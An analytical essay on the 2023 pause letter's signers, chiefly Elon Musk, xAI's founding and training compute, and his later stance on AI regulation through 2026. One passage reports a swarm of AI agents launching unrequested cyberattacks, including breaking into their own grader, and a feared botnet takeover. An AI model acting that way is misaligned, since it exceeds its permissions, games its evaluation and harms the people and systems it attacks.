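Other signers disagreed with the request itself. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought FLI had asked for the wrong thing for the wrong reasons. Perilli told the students that he did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing, although the letter he had just signed asked for that. One anonymous signer had not read the whole text.

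The signers' reasons varied. Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. A cautious manager can cite a public appeal by well-known experts. He believed the labs had slowed down but admitted that it was impossible to know. Perilli doubted that people with a chance to build the first artificial general intelligence would let researchers or ethicists get in their way. He valued the letter for the attention it drew from the press and regulators.

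Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, also had regulators in mind, saying that they would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not. Joe Kwon, who worked on making AI models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew public attention to the risks and to proposed regulations, even if the moratorium failed.

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter he signed. "Doomsday is not upon us," he told the students. He was more worried about present dangers, such as convincing phishing emails and political polarisation. He signed because he saw the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Helping to train a very large model later would not have contradicted what he believed when he signed,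 but campaigning for an unregulated AI industry would have. The same probably holds for many other respondents, since none of them thought AI could be left entirely to the market.

James Koppel, a software researcher, was much stricter. He did not think anyone could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4, and he argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to try. A signer who shared Koppel's beliefs and then worked on such a system would be open to the charge behind the abstention reading. The signature alone doesn't show whether a signer agreed with Koppel or Vardi.

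Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for an MIT course, without peer review, and heard from only about 0.1% of signers. People willing to spend half an hour discussing the letter may have thought harder about it than most signers. Interviewees could check how the paper represented them, so misquotation is unlikely. But most of the people quoted by name are academics, and Struckman and Kupiec identify none of them as working at a frontier lab at the time. The signers whose later conduct has caused the most argument are therefore largely missing.

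Another weakness is that nearly all the dated interviews took place between 20 April and 8 May, when the letter was already famous and no frontier lab had announced a pause. By then, anyone who had hoped for one in March had a reason to remember being more realistic. Earlier evidence suggests that hindsight is not the full explanation. On 30 March, Axios found little expectation of a slowdown. Soon after signing, Bengio wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he had signed to alert the public, and he called the hope of persuading the technology giants "slim".

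### Asking for something one does not expect

These low expectations fit the reading of the letter as a warning. People who sign a request without expecting anyone to grant it presumably want something else, and the students' respondents mostly wanted to draw attention to the issue. Tallinn similarly said in the Future of Life Institute's September 2023 press release that he had supported the letter to make AI experts' fears known, and that he wanted to see how people would respond. But Aguirre insisted in the same press release that the letter "wasn't just a warning", because it had also proposed policies.

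Critics can reply that people sacrifice nothing by signing a demand they think is unrealistic. A professor who asks Google to stop training large models loses nothing if Google refuses, and little if it agrees. A lab head who is sure the other labs will refuse can gain a reputation for caution without changing anything. Signers' low expectations therefore fit the charge that some people signed for credit about as well as they fit the view that people signed as a warning.

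Bengio answered the complaint that the letter was futile by comparing it to campaigning on climate change. He wrote that those efforts do not seem to be working either, but that this is no reason to give up, because any step in the right direction can reduce later damage. He thought it worth starting a discussion involving all of society, even with little hope of quick results. He also suspected that many people inside the companies wanted regulation that would bind everyone, since the less cautious firms had gained an advantage after ChatGPT.

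On this view, a signature is useful because of what other people learn from it. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, a commentary on a statement FLI organised in 2025, makes a more general version of the argument. Its author wanted to create common knowledge, in which people share a worry and know that others share it, and thought this could be done without asking for a particular policy. Tegmark similarly wanted to make it safe to discuss slowing down.

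That is a good reason to sign a statement of concern, but a weaker reason to sign a specific request to stop training for six months, especially if the signer disagrees with it. Readers who saw Vardi's or Perilli's name on the letter would naturally, but wrongly, have taken it as support for a pause.

Struckman and Kupiec defended the concrete demand because it had brought experts together and set off hundreds of conversations. Koppel, too, thought the aim was to get as many people as possible behind "some common ground". FLI wrote in its FAQ that it was fine for signers not to agree "a hundred percent", and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI was among those who signed with reservations. Because signers didn't have to agree with the whole letter, the list of names shows how many people were worried much more clearly than how many wanted the labs to stop.

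Some signers had more to lose than others. An employee who publicly asks an employer to halt its main project takes a risk that a professor elsewhere does not. A company about to train a model more powerful than GPT-4 would have lost a lot from a successful pause. The complaint that signers sacrificed nothing therefore applies most to those who lost nothing if the labs refused and stood to benefit if they agreed.

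## Elon Musk and the founding of xAI in 2023

When FLI published the pause letter with Elon Musk's name on it, Musk already controlled an AI company, although the public did not know that yet. The order of events that spring and the size of the models xAI trained before the pause window closed both affect how his signature looks.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| By 27 February | Musk is recruiting researchers for a rival to OpenAI |
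| 9 March | X.AI Corp. comes into existence in Nevada |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | Date on the pause letter; the pause window opens |
| 28 March | FLI publishes the letter, with Musk among the signers |
| Mid-April | Journalists report a large chip purchase and the Nevada filing; Musk talks about "TruthGPT" |
| 16 June | Musk says he never expected anyone to agree to a pause |
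| 12 July | Musk announces xAI |
| August | xAI has a first model, Grok-0, and probably starts training Grok-1 |
| 22 September | The pause window closes |
| October | xAI finishes training Grok-1 |
| Early November | xAI releases Grok-1 |

### Hiring and incorporation before the letter

A month before the letter came out, Reuters' *Elon Musk recruits team to develop OpenAI's ChatGPT rival* (2023), dated 28 February, relayed a report by The Information that Musk had approached AI researchers "in recent weeks" about a new lab. One of them was Igor Babuschkin, who had recently left DeepMind. *Compute-intensive models* lists him as an author on OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the model that FLI would use as its limit.

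By mid-April Musk had brought in Babuschkin and about half a dozen other engineers, according to Today in the Markets. People who knew his plans said OpenAI's rapid progress had led him to begin exploring a rival company early in 2023.

X.AI Corp. was incorporated in Nevada on 9 March 2023. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from the state's online business registry, gives that date for both the company's formation and its for-profit articles of incorporation. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* reports that Musk was the sole director and that the company authorised the sale of 100 million shares.

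The date Musk signed the letter is less certain. Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, reported his name on the list as soon as the letter was out, so he had signed by 28 March. FLI had been approaching people for weeks, and he could have agreed earlier. But the letter asks labs not to go beyond GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March, and that request would have meant little to outsiders who had not yet seen the model. He therefore most likely signed between 14 and 28 March, five to nineteen days after the incorporation.

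Musk may instead have agreed to an earlier draft before 9 March. FLI had at least one earlier version, which Sam Altman complained about. Even if he did, Musk was probably already recruiting for the company by then.

The Verge's live coverage of the 2026 trial between Musk and OpenAI, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, reverses the order, putting the signature shortly before the incorporation. The state's record is better evidence, and OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk a year earlier gave the same order as the record. In them, OpenAI (2025) alleged that he supported the moratorium "days after the clandestine incorporation" of his company. The lawyers named on that document include William Savitt, who questioned Musk about the letter at the trial. The reversal is therefore probably a mistake in the live coverage.

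Calling xAI's founding "clandestine" is only partly fair. Reuters had reported in February that Musk wanted to start a rival lab, but the public did not learn that he had incorporated one until mid-April, after The Wall Street Journal obtained the filing, as Silicon Republic reported.

### From the chip purchase to the July launch

At about the same time, Silicon Republic relayed a Business Insider report that Musk had recently bought 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which companies train AI models, for one of Twitter's two remaining data centres. A source told Business Insider that the purchase showed he was "committed", because Twitter had little other reason to spend so much on GPUs. "Recently" could mean before or after he signed the letter.

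In a two-part interview with the Fox News host Tucker Carlson in mid-April, about three weeks after the letter came out, Musk proposed an alternative to ChatGPT that he called "TruthGPT".

OpenAI alleged that Musk continued to keep his company secret after the letter. According to its counterclaims, his personal lawyer demanded confidential documents a few weeks after the letter "without ever disclosing" that Musk was building a competitor. Two weeks after getting them, Musk suggested on national television that OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft was improper. OpenAI dates that interview to mid-May, so he must have received the documents around the start of the month, when newspapers had already been writing about his company for two weeks. OpenAI's complaint about his silence in March is reasonable, but its staff almost certainly knew about xAI by May.

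Musk announced xAI on 12 July, when the company had a website but no products. *Elon Musk once said 'with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.'* (Pastis, 2023) describes his involvement with AI before then as "fits and starts". On 14 July, Musk said he wanted "to build a good AGI" whose overarching purpose was to understand the universe, McBride and Metz reported. He planned to train xAI's models to be "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking", according to Fortune (2023). He had told Carlson something similar in April.

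The same Fortune article quoted the letter's argument that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". When Musk signed the letter, he was the only director of a new AI company.

### What xAI trained during the pause window

Founding xAI did not breach the letter, but training a model more powerful than GPT-4 before 22 September would have.

xAI's first model was Grok-0, which had 33 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. *Grok*, an analyst's page on xAI's models, dates it to August 2023, inside the pause window. Grok-1 followed in November. xAI claimed to have trained Grok-1 in two months, according to Vector Institute's *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?*, and the training finished in October. If so, it began in August, and between three and seven weeks of it fell inside the window.

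When Grok came out, the blog post *Grok This* gave two admittedly pedantic reasons why the release did not breach the letter: FLI had asked for a six-month pause and seven months had passed, and FLI was worried about systems more powerful than GPT-4, which Grok was not. The first reason fails because the letter asked labs to pause training, not releases, and xAI was almost certainly training Grok-1 before the six months were up. Whether xAI complied therefore depends on how Grok-1 compared with GPT-4.

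Grok-1 is not on Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which suggests that training it took less than half of the estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations used for GPT-4. At the time of the Vector Institute's analysis, xAI had not released details of the training data or hardware, but the model's size allows a rough check of this.

Researchers often estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters a model uses by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it processes in training, and then by six. Grok-1 has 314 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of them for any one token, about 79 billion according to the Vector Institute. Training therefore took about 6 × 79 billion operations per token, or 4.7 × 10¹¹.

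At that rate, Grok-1 would have had to process about 44 trillion tokens to reach GPT-4's estimated compute. Meta used 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1-405B, one of the largest models of 2024. Training Grok-1 on that much text would have taken about 7.4 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of GPT-4's estimate. Training Grok-0 on it would have taken about 15% of GPT-4's estimate.

The GPT-4 figure is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ in Epoch AI's table. But even to match the bottom of that range, Grok-1 would have needed about 17 trillion training tokens, more than Meta used to train its model a year later.

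The chips set a looser limit. If xAI had run 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 60 days at 41% of their peak speed, it would have performed 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, the same as the estimate for GPT-4. Nvidia reached about 41% when training its own Nemotron-4 model. It isn't clear that xAI had that many H100s, or that it used the chips from the Twitter purchase at all. Musk may have had enough hardware to match that total, but the amount of text required makes it very unlikely that he did.

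Grok-1 was below the letter's limit in measured ability as well as in compute. In its November announcement, xAI reported that Grok-1 scored 73% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and 63.2% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. OpenAI had reported 86.4% and 67% for GPT-4 in March. The gap in programming is small, and xAI chose which tests to publish, but a company announcing its first model has no reason to understate its results.

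xAI first went above it with Grok-2, released on 13 August 2024, almost eleven months after the window closed. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.0 × 10²⁵ operations. That is within the margin of error for GPT-4, but xAI itself stated that Grok-2 used more compute than GPT-4. So xAI trained nothing above the threshold during the six months, as far as anyone can tell from outside. A company that had only begun hiring that winter would have struggled to do so even if it had tried.

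### Musk's explanations in 2023

Musk first explained in June that he had wanted to go on record and had not expected a pause. According to Mollman, he also warned that day of "potentially a catastrophic outcome" if people were careless in creating artificial general intelligence. He thought a good outcome was more likely, but wanted to reduce the chance that something would go wrong. He did not mention in those remarks that his own company was about to start building such systems.

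In July, Musk said he was building AI systems because a pause did not seem realistic. *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) says he stressed the need to "create a third option", and sums up his reasoning as a belief that he might as well be the one to win the race. The article's summary makes his plan sound more aggressive than his own words did at the time.

The two explanations are consistent, since someone can want a pause, expect none and prepare for a race. But the July explanation must be incomplete, because Musk began hiring, and approached Babuschkin, before FLI had publicly asked anyone to pause. Either he had decided by February that a pause was hopeless, or he had other reasons for founding the company.

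### The letter in court

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed its charitable mission and enriched themselves. The case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk was really trying to undercut its growth and help xAI, according to Fortune (2026).

Savitt, who cross-examined Musk for OpenAI, implied that Musk's worries about safety grew sharper "whenever someone else had the wheel", in the words of Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). He did not dispute that AI was dangerous. On 29 April he asked Musk whether a for-profit AI company creates a safety risk, and Musk agreed that it does. Musk also answered "Yes" when asked whether xAI had the same problem, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse.

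The next day, Savitt asked why Musk had not disclosed xAI when he signed the pause letter, and Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signers. The Verge reported the quotation in its live coverage. In its log for the same morning, KTVU mentioned questions about the timing of xAI but not the letter.

Musk was right that the letter was not binding, but Savitt had asked about disclosure, and a signer's commercial interests matter to readers either way. Many people presumably gave the letter more weight because the head of Tesla had signed it, and some would have given it less if they had known he was starting a competitor to OpenAI. In his defence, FLI's letter did not ask signers to declare their interests, and his recruiting had been in the news.

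Other testimony suggests Musk had seen AI development as a race for years. Brockman described a staff meeting in February 2018 at which Musk announced that he was leaving OpenAI to work on AI at Tesla. By Brockman's account, Musk said he would not work on safety because the most important thing was catching up, and added, "If the sheep are dictating safety and the wolves are not, there's no purpose." Josh Achiam, another OpenAI employee, remembered Musk wanting to build AGI very fast because he was afraid of what others would do with it. When Achiam told him this was reckless, Musk called him a jackass.

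Both witnesses, Brockman and Achiam, had money at stake and were recalling a meeting from eight years earlier. Musk's lawyers put the potential value of Brockman's share of OpenAI at more than $30 billion, and Achiam said his was worth over $50 million. Still, the two accounts agree on the main point, and Musk's remark about the wolves is not especially damaging to him, since it is a blunt version of the argument that unilateral restraint achieves nothing.

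On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case. Musk said he would appeal.

The jurors rejected Musk's claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment because he had missed the time limit for filing them, and their verdict settled nothing about the pause letter. The defence most closely related to the founding of xAI was OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted with "unclean hands" by trying to hire away its employees for a rival business. The jurors never reached that argument, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

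The judge had also kept the wider debate about AI safety out of the trial as far as she could. *Key Takeaways from Musk's OpenAI Trial Testimony*, by Seetharaman, Bensinger and colleagues, reported that when Musk's lawyer argued that the risk of extinction was real, she called it "ironic" that his client was creating a company "in the exact space". She said this while limiting what an expert could say, and she made no finding about Musk's motives in 2023.

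### Slowing OpenAI or joining a race

Grok-1 stayed well below the limit, so a joint pause would not have delayed xAI at all, which supports the strategic reading. For the same reason, xAI's compliance, which would otherwise be good evidence for the conditional reading, doesn't show that Musk would have held back for the sake of a joint pause.

It is less clear how much time Musk could have gained. OpenAI alleged in its counterclaims that the effect of a moratorium "would have been to stall OpenAI" while Musk and others caught up. That is hard to reconcile with Altman's statement that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, because if that was true, a six-month pause would have delayed little. Musk may not have known that in March, though, and a signer who believed the reports that GPT-5 was already in training would have expected a pause to hurt OpenAI.

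Musk was already building a team when he asked for a pause. This counts against the simplest form of the conditional reading, in which he reluctantly joined the race after the labs refused to stop. A version that fits the dates is that he may have expected a race for years and prepared to enter it, but still been willing to stop if everyone else did. His remarks in June and July 2023 and the testimony about 2018 are consistent with that account.

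A signer like that had a good reason to announce xAI in March. If the labs were in an assurance game, a public promise from a new lab to stay below GPT-4 would have made the others slightly more willing to pause. A company without a model would have given up almost nothing by making that promise. Musk instead asked other labs to stop and said nothing about his own. A founder who is still hiring engineers and buying chips has ordinary reasons not to alert competitors, but those reasons fit someone thinking about competition better than someone trying to arrange a pause.

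This evidence supports the strategic reading somewhat better than the conditional one, as long as the strategic reading claims only that Musk had competing with OpenAI in mind when he signed. There is much less support for the stronger claim that he signed to slow OpenAI down. In its counterclaims, OpenAI infers that purpose from the timing and cites no message in which Musk states it. Savitt confronted Musk with old emails on other subjects, such as how much of OpenAI's research should be public, but his reported questions about the letter relied only on the timing.

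## Musk's record on AI rules and slowdowns since 2024

In 2023 nobody offered Musk a joint slowdown. From 2024 on, he had several chances to back rules or commitments that would apply to both xAI and its competitors. By August 2024 xAI had passed GPT-4's estimated training compute, so he would also have had to give something up by holding back. If the conditional reading is right, he should have supported at least the serious offers, and xAI should have kept its promises.

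### A California bill that would have covered xAI

On 26 August 2024 Musk wrote on X that it was "a tough call" but that California "should probably pass" SB 1047, an AI safety bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, nearly five times the estimate for GPT-4. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down completely and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month after Musk's post, so xAI never had to comply.

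Musk's support for the bill is the strongest evidence in his record for the conditional reading. The bill would have bound every large developer, and xAI was about to become one, since Grok 3, which it released the following February, was well over the threshold. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time and may have enjoyed backing a bill that it opposed. But the bill put no cap on training, so it would have done little to hold OpenAI back while xAI caught up, and a young company would probably have found the paperwork harder than an established one. Because the bill had no such cap, his support shows that he accepted compulsory precautions, but not that he would have accepted a pause.

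### Promises made in Seoul and Brussels

xAI had already made a voluntary promise that May. At a summit in Seoul, it was one of 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define which risks would be intolerable, and the company was not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that level. This was a form of joint restraint, although each company could choose its own limits.

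xAI published a draft on 10 February 2025, as the Paris summit opened. The draft covered only future models, and xAI said it would produce a revised version within three months. It missed that date and published the finished framework on 20 August, more than three months late. In the meantime it had released Grok 4, its most powerful model so far, without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly for this. The report on Grok 4 came out in August too.

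Some other signatories were also late, and a missed deadline is better evidence of low priority than of bad faith. But publishing a document on time is about the easiest way for a lab to show its rivals that it keeps agreements. Anyone hoping for a joint pause needs rivals to believe that, so xAI's record on the Seoul commitments counts mildly against the conditional reading.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which was published in July 2025. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI law, and its other two chapters cover transparency and copyright. xAI complained that other parts of the law and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

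That choice fits Musk's signature on the pause letter quite well. The safety chapter covers severe risks from the most powerful models, and FLI focused mainly on those risks in 2023, not on copyright. Signing also added little to xAI's obligations, because the law's safety duties applied to it either way. This is slight evidence for the conditional and warning readings over the strategic one.

In FLI's AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts grades the leading AI companies on matters such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and openness. xAI received a D− in December 2024 and a D in both July and December 2025. Anthropic received the highest grade each time, a C or C+. Musk's early donation to FLI would, if anything, have made a low grade for xAI less likely.

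The grades are weak evidence of whether Musk would accept restraint if others did, because a company can be careless and still sincerely want a law that binds everybody. They are hard to reconcile with the letter's open-ended principle that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good. But the whole field fell short of that principle. In July 2025 the panel gave no company more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses humans.

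Musk did not sign FLI's October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Its proposed prohibition would have applied to all developers, so a sincere supporter of joint restraint had a reason to sign. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign either, and a person can want a slowdown without wanting a ban. But Musk signed FLI's 2023 pause letter when he had no model and did not sign the 2025 statement when he had one of the largest, as the strategic reading predicts.

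### How large xAI became

Over these two years, xAI trained models that far exceeded the pause letter's limit. The compute figures in the table are Epoch AI's estimates, except the one for Grok-1, which is inferred from the model's absence from Epoch AI's list.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (operations) | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | Below 10²⁵ | Less than half |
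| Grok-2 | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 times |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Roughly 4 × 10²⁶ | About 20 times |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | About 24 times |

The jump from Grok-2 to Grok 3 came from Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI started running about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips there in the summer of 2024, after roughly four months of work, and had doubled the number of chips by early 2025. It then began work on a second, larger site nearby.

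In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI. Citing SpaceX's earnings call that August, Duprey (2026) reports in *Gang of 3* that the company spent $18.37 billion on capital investment in the quarter, including $15.83 billion on computing for AI. The AI computing spending was about six times the AI business's revenue of $2.56 billion. Musk said the company was building capacity "faster than anyone else, we believe", and gave a tentative target of 20 gigawatts by the end of 2027. That is some 140 times the power drawn by the original Colossus, estimated at around 140 megawatts based on about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

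This does little to settle which reading is right, because the conditional reading allows xAI to race as hard as it likes while its rivals keep going. But a company spending $16 billion a quarter on data centres loses far more by holding back than one still hiring its first engineers. Musk's statements in favour of restraint after 2024 therefore deserve more credit than those of 2023, provided he acted on them.

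Musk was also behind in AI development. *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that in July 2026 he admitted he had been "clearly wrong" about Anthropic and that no other company had released a model as good as its best. On 25 August, *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Musk had given a reason why his company needed to build powerful AI before others did, though Landymore could make no sense of it. Musk endorsed a slowdown less than three weeks later.

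### "Dario is right"

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay arguing that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of development. The first was that, since about that summer, AI had been speeding up its own development by helping to build the next generation of models. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, including an attempt to break into the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, equally out of line with its makers' wishes, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

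Amodei had not supported the pause proposed in the 2023 letter and still thought it had "made little sense" at the time. He argued that the labs would have had nothing useful to do with the extra months, since the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He wrote that studying them to learn about the dangers of advanced AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models were capable enough to learn from, and he thought that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk.

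He was not proposing a halt. Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm that they had done so. His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise get in the way.
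3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did. Amodei described that step as the key to verifying any later promise about pace. Outsiders had no such check on the labs in 2023. A lab can also take this step without stopping any work.

Altman replied on the same day. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reproduces his post, in which he agreed with Amodei about pacing, called independent evaluators "a great idea" and said "we will do the same". Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right" (Brewster, *'Dario is right'*, 2026). Brewster puts Altman's reply first, while Wheatley puts Musk's first. If Brewster has the order right, a rival had already made a specific promise when Musk replied, and Musk chose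 not to match it.

President Donald Trump rejected the idea the next day. At his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, he told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen. Amodei had asked Washington to exempt the companies from competition law so they could coordinate on safety, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. On 14 September, Trump called the whole premise a "sick conspiracy", according to Grech (2026), *Dario Is Right*.

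Grech, a political commentator, accused Musk and Altman of cowardice. He argued that they had agreed with Amodei when doing so carried no risk, then kept quiet once the president objected. He saw the same pattern in Musk's signature on the pause letter. His argument treats the two men too much alike. Altman had made a promise that people could later check, and by the end of the month OpenAI had postponed a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to The News International's *Tech CEOs meet Trump as AI slowdown calls intensify* (2026). Grech also wrote only five days after the essay, which is early to judge whether anyone will follow through.

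He has a better case about Musk. Trump's refusal made the second step, an agreed slowdown, much harder, because companies that agree to slow down risk breaking competition law. A sincere supporter could therefore have kept training at full speed after 13 September without being inconsistent. The first step, inviting evaluators in, didn't require cooperation from the president or a rival. xAI could have done this while continuing to train, and it would have made any later promise to slow down easier to believe. None of the reports from the following weeks mentions such an offer from xAI.

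Musk's reply does not easily fit a crude version of the strategic reading. If every lab slowed down equally, their order would stay the same, and in September 2026 xAI was behind Anthropic. A trailing lab gains only if the leaders slow down more than it does. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raised the corresponding suspicion about Amodei, whose company was winning the race and preparing to go public, and objected to letting the industry regulate itself at all. Musk, by contrast, was endorsing a plan that might have kept his company behind. Judging whether he meant it depends a good deal on what he was telling the president at about the same time.

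### The regulator that Musk reportedly opposed

During the summer the White House had considered a new body to oversee the most powerful AI models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed it, basing it on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. AI companies would fund the body, which would set safety standards and test frontier models before release. Trump's staff got as far as circulating a draft executive order, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

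Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia each urged Trump to drop the plan for a private body to oversee AI. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported this on 17 September, and 정 (2026) summarised the story in Korean in *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜*. They feared that the body would concentrate influence in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also objected to how it would be made up and run, and preferred to keep the existing rules. The White House did not go ahead with the plan.

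It is unclear whether Musk spoke to Trump before or after endorsing Amodei's essay with "Dario is right", but both accounts place the conversations close to the endorsement. Duprey dates them to the week before his 17 September article, the same week that ended with the endorsement. The Korean summary gives the period as "recent weeks".

If the story is accurate, it is the most damaging item in Musk's record since 2024. He had asked for strong regulation in June 2023, and the pause letter had called for outside audits and new regulators. The proposed body would have tested his competitors' models as well as his own, and it was much closer to being adopted than any 2023 proposal. Under the conditional reading, a sincere signer would have tried to improve such a proposal, but Musk reportedly helped stop it.

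His reported objection was understandable, though, since few people would want their three strongest competitors to dominate the body that decides when they can release a product. The alternatives also didn't include a government agency. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, found that industry would have run either of the models under consideration. A signer who wanted public regulation could oppose both, but one would expect him to ask for a public regulator instead. The three men reportedly argued for leaving things as they were.

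Musk's influence is also hard to judge. Constantin reported on 4 September that Zuckerberg had already called Trump about the regulator. Trump's advisers were divided too. His chief of staff and his Treasury secretary wanted more oversight, while David Sacks, who advised him on AI, wanted as little as possible. All the accounts of Musk's part come from reporting on private conversations, so he may have said something more qualified than "no".

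### The White House accord

xAI did make one commitment after September's exchange. On 29 September, at the White House, Musk signed the Accord on Super Intelligence for the company. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed too, and so did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up. They are to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

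The outside auditor is the part of the accord closest to Amodei's first step. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry". But an auditor who assesses a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator with an employee's access, and no part of the accord limits how fast anyone may develop AI. It also has no penalties or timetable, as Stan pointed out in *'This is a start'* (2026), though Trump called it "morally binding".

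The accord's origins lend some support to the strategic reading. Stan relays reports that Zuckerberg came up with the idea and circulated the draft, and that Huang gathered support for it. So two of the three men who had reportedly argued against a regulator supplied the voluntary substitute, and the third signed it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the result as self-regulation. But Amodei also signed, telling reporters that it was only "a start", so a signature alone doesn't show whether someone wanted stronger rules or wanted to avoid them. Musk's signature would be better evidence if xAI appointed an auditor and published the auditor's findings. xAI was late with the Seoul framework, which is a reason to wait for those findings before giving it credit.

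By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei had gone on to propose a law that would require them and set speed limits on AI that improves itself. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on these proposals published on 2 December, has sections on Anthropic's voluntary measures and OpenAI's wish to slow down, but none on xAI. That omission is weak evidence by itself, but there are also no reports that xAI had let evaluators in or delayed a model.

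Musk had set his 20-gigawatt target in August, before Amodei's essay, and none of the later reports mentions him lowering it. Keeping the target would not directly contradict "Dario is right", because Amodei had asked for slower progress rather than a halt, and there was no agreement on pace for xAI to break.

The reported lobbying and the lack of an offer on evaluators suggest somewhat more strongly that Musk wants the leaders to slow down while he catches up than that he is waiting for a joint agreement, as the conditional reading holds. His support for SB 1047 remains the main evidence for the conditional reading, but it dates from two years earlier, when xAI had much less invested in the race.

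## Signers who ran or financed AI companies

Other signers besides Musk had money in AI. When they signed, Emad Mostaque was running a company that made popular but fairly small models, and Connor Leahy was running one that worked mainly on safety. Jaan Tallinn, who had helped found FLI, owned part of Anthropic, one of the labs FLI wanted to stop. Anthropic later grew into one of the most valuable companies in the world.

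### Emad Mostaque and Stability AI

Mostaque told Wired, in *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, that the people making these systems had themselves called them a possible threat to humanity and had no plan to remove the risk entirely. He argued for a pause in which everyone would "put commercial priorities to the side" and take stock. But on Twitter he wrote that he did not agree with everything in the letter and did not think a six-month pause was the best idea.

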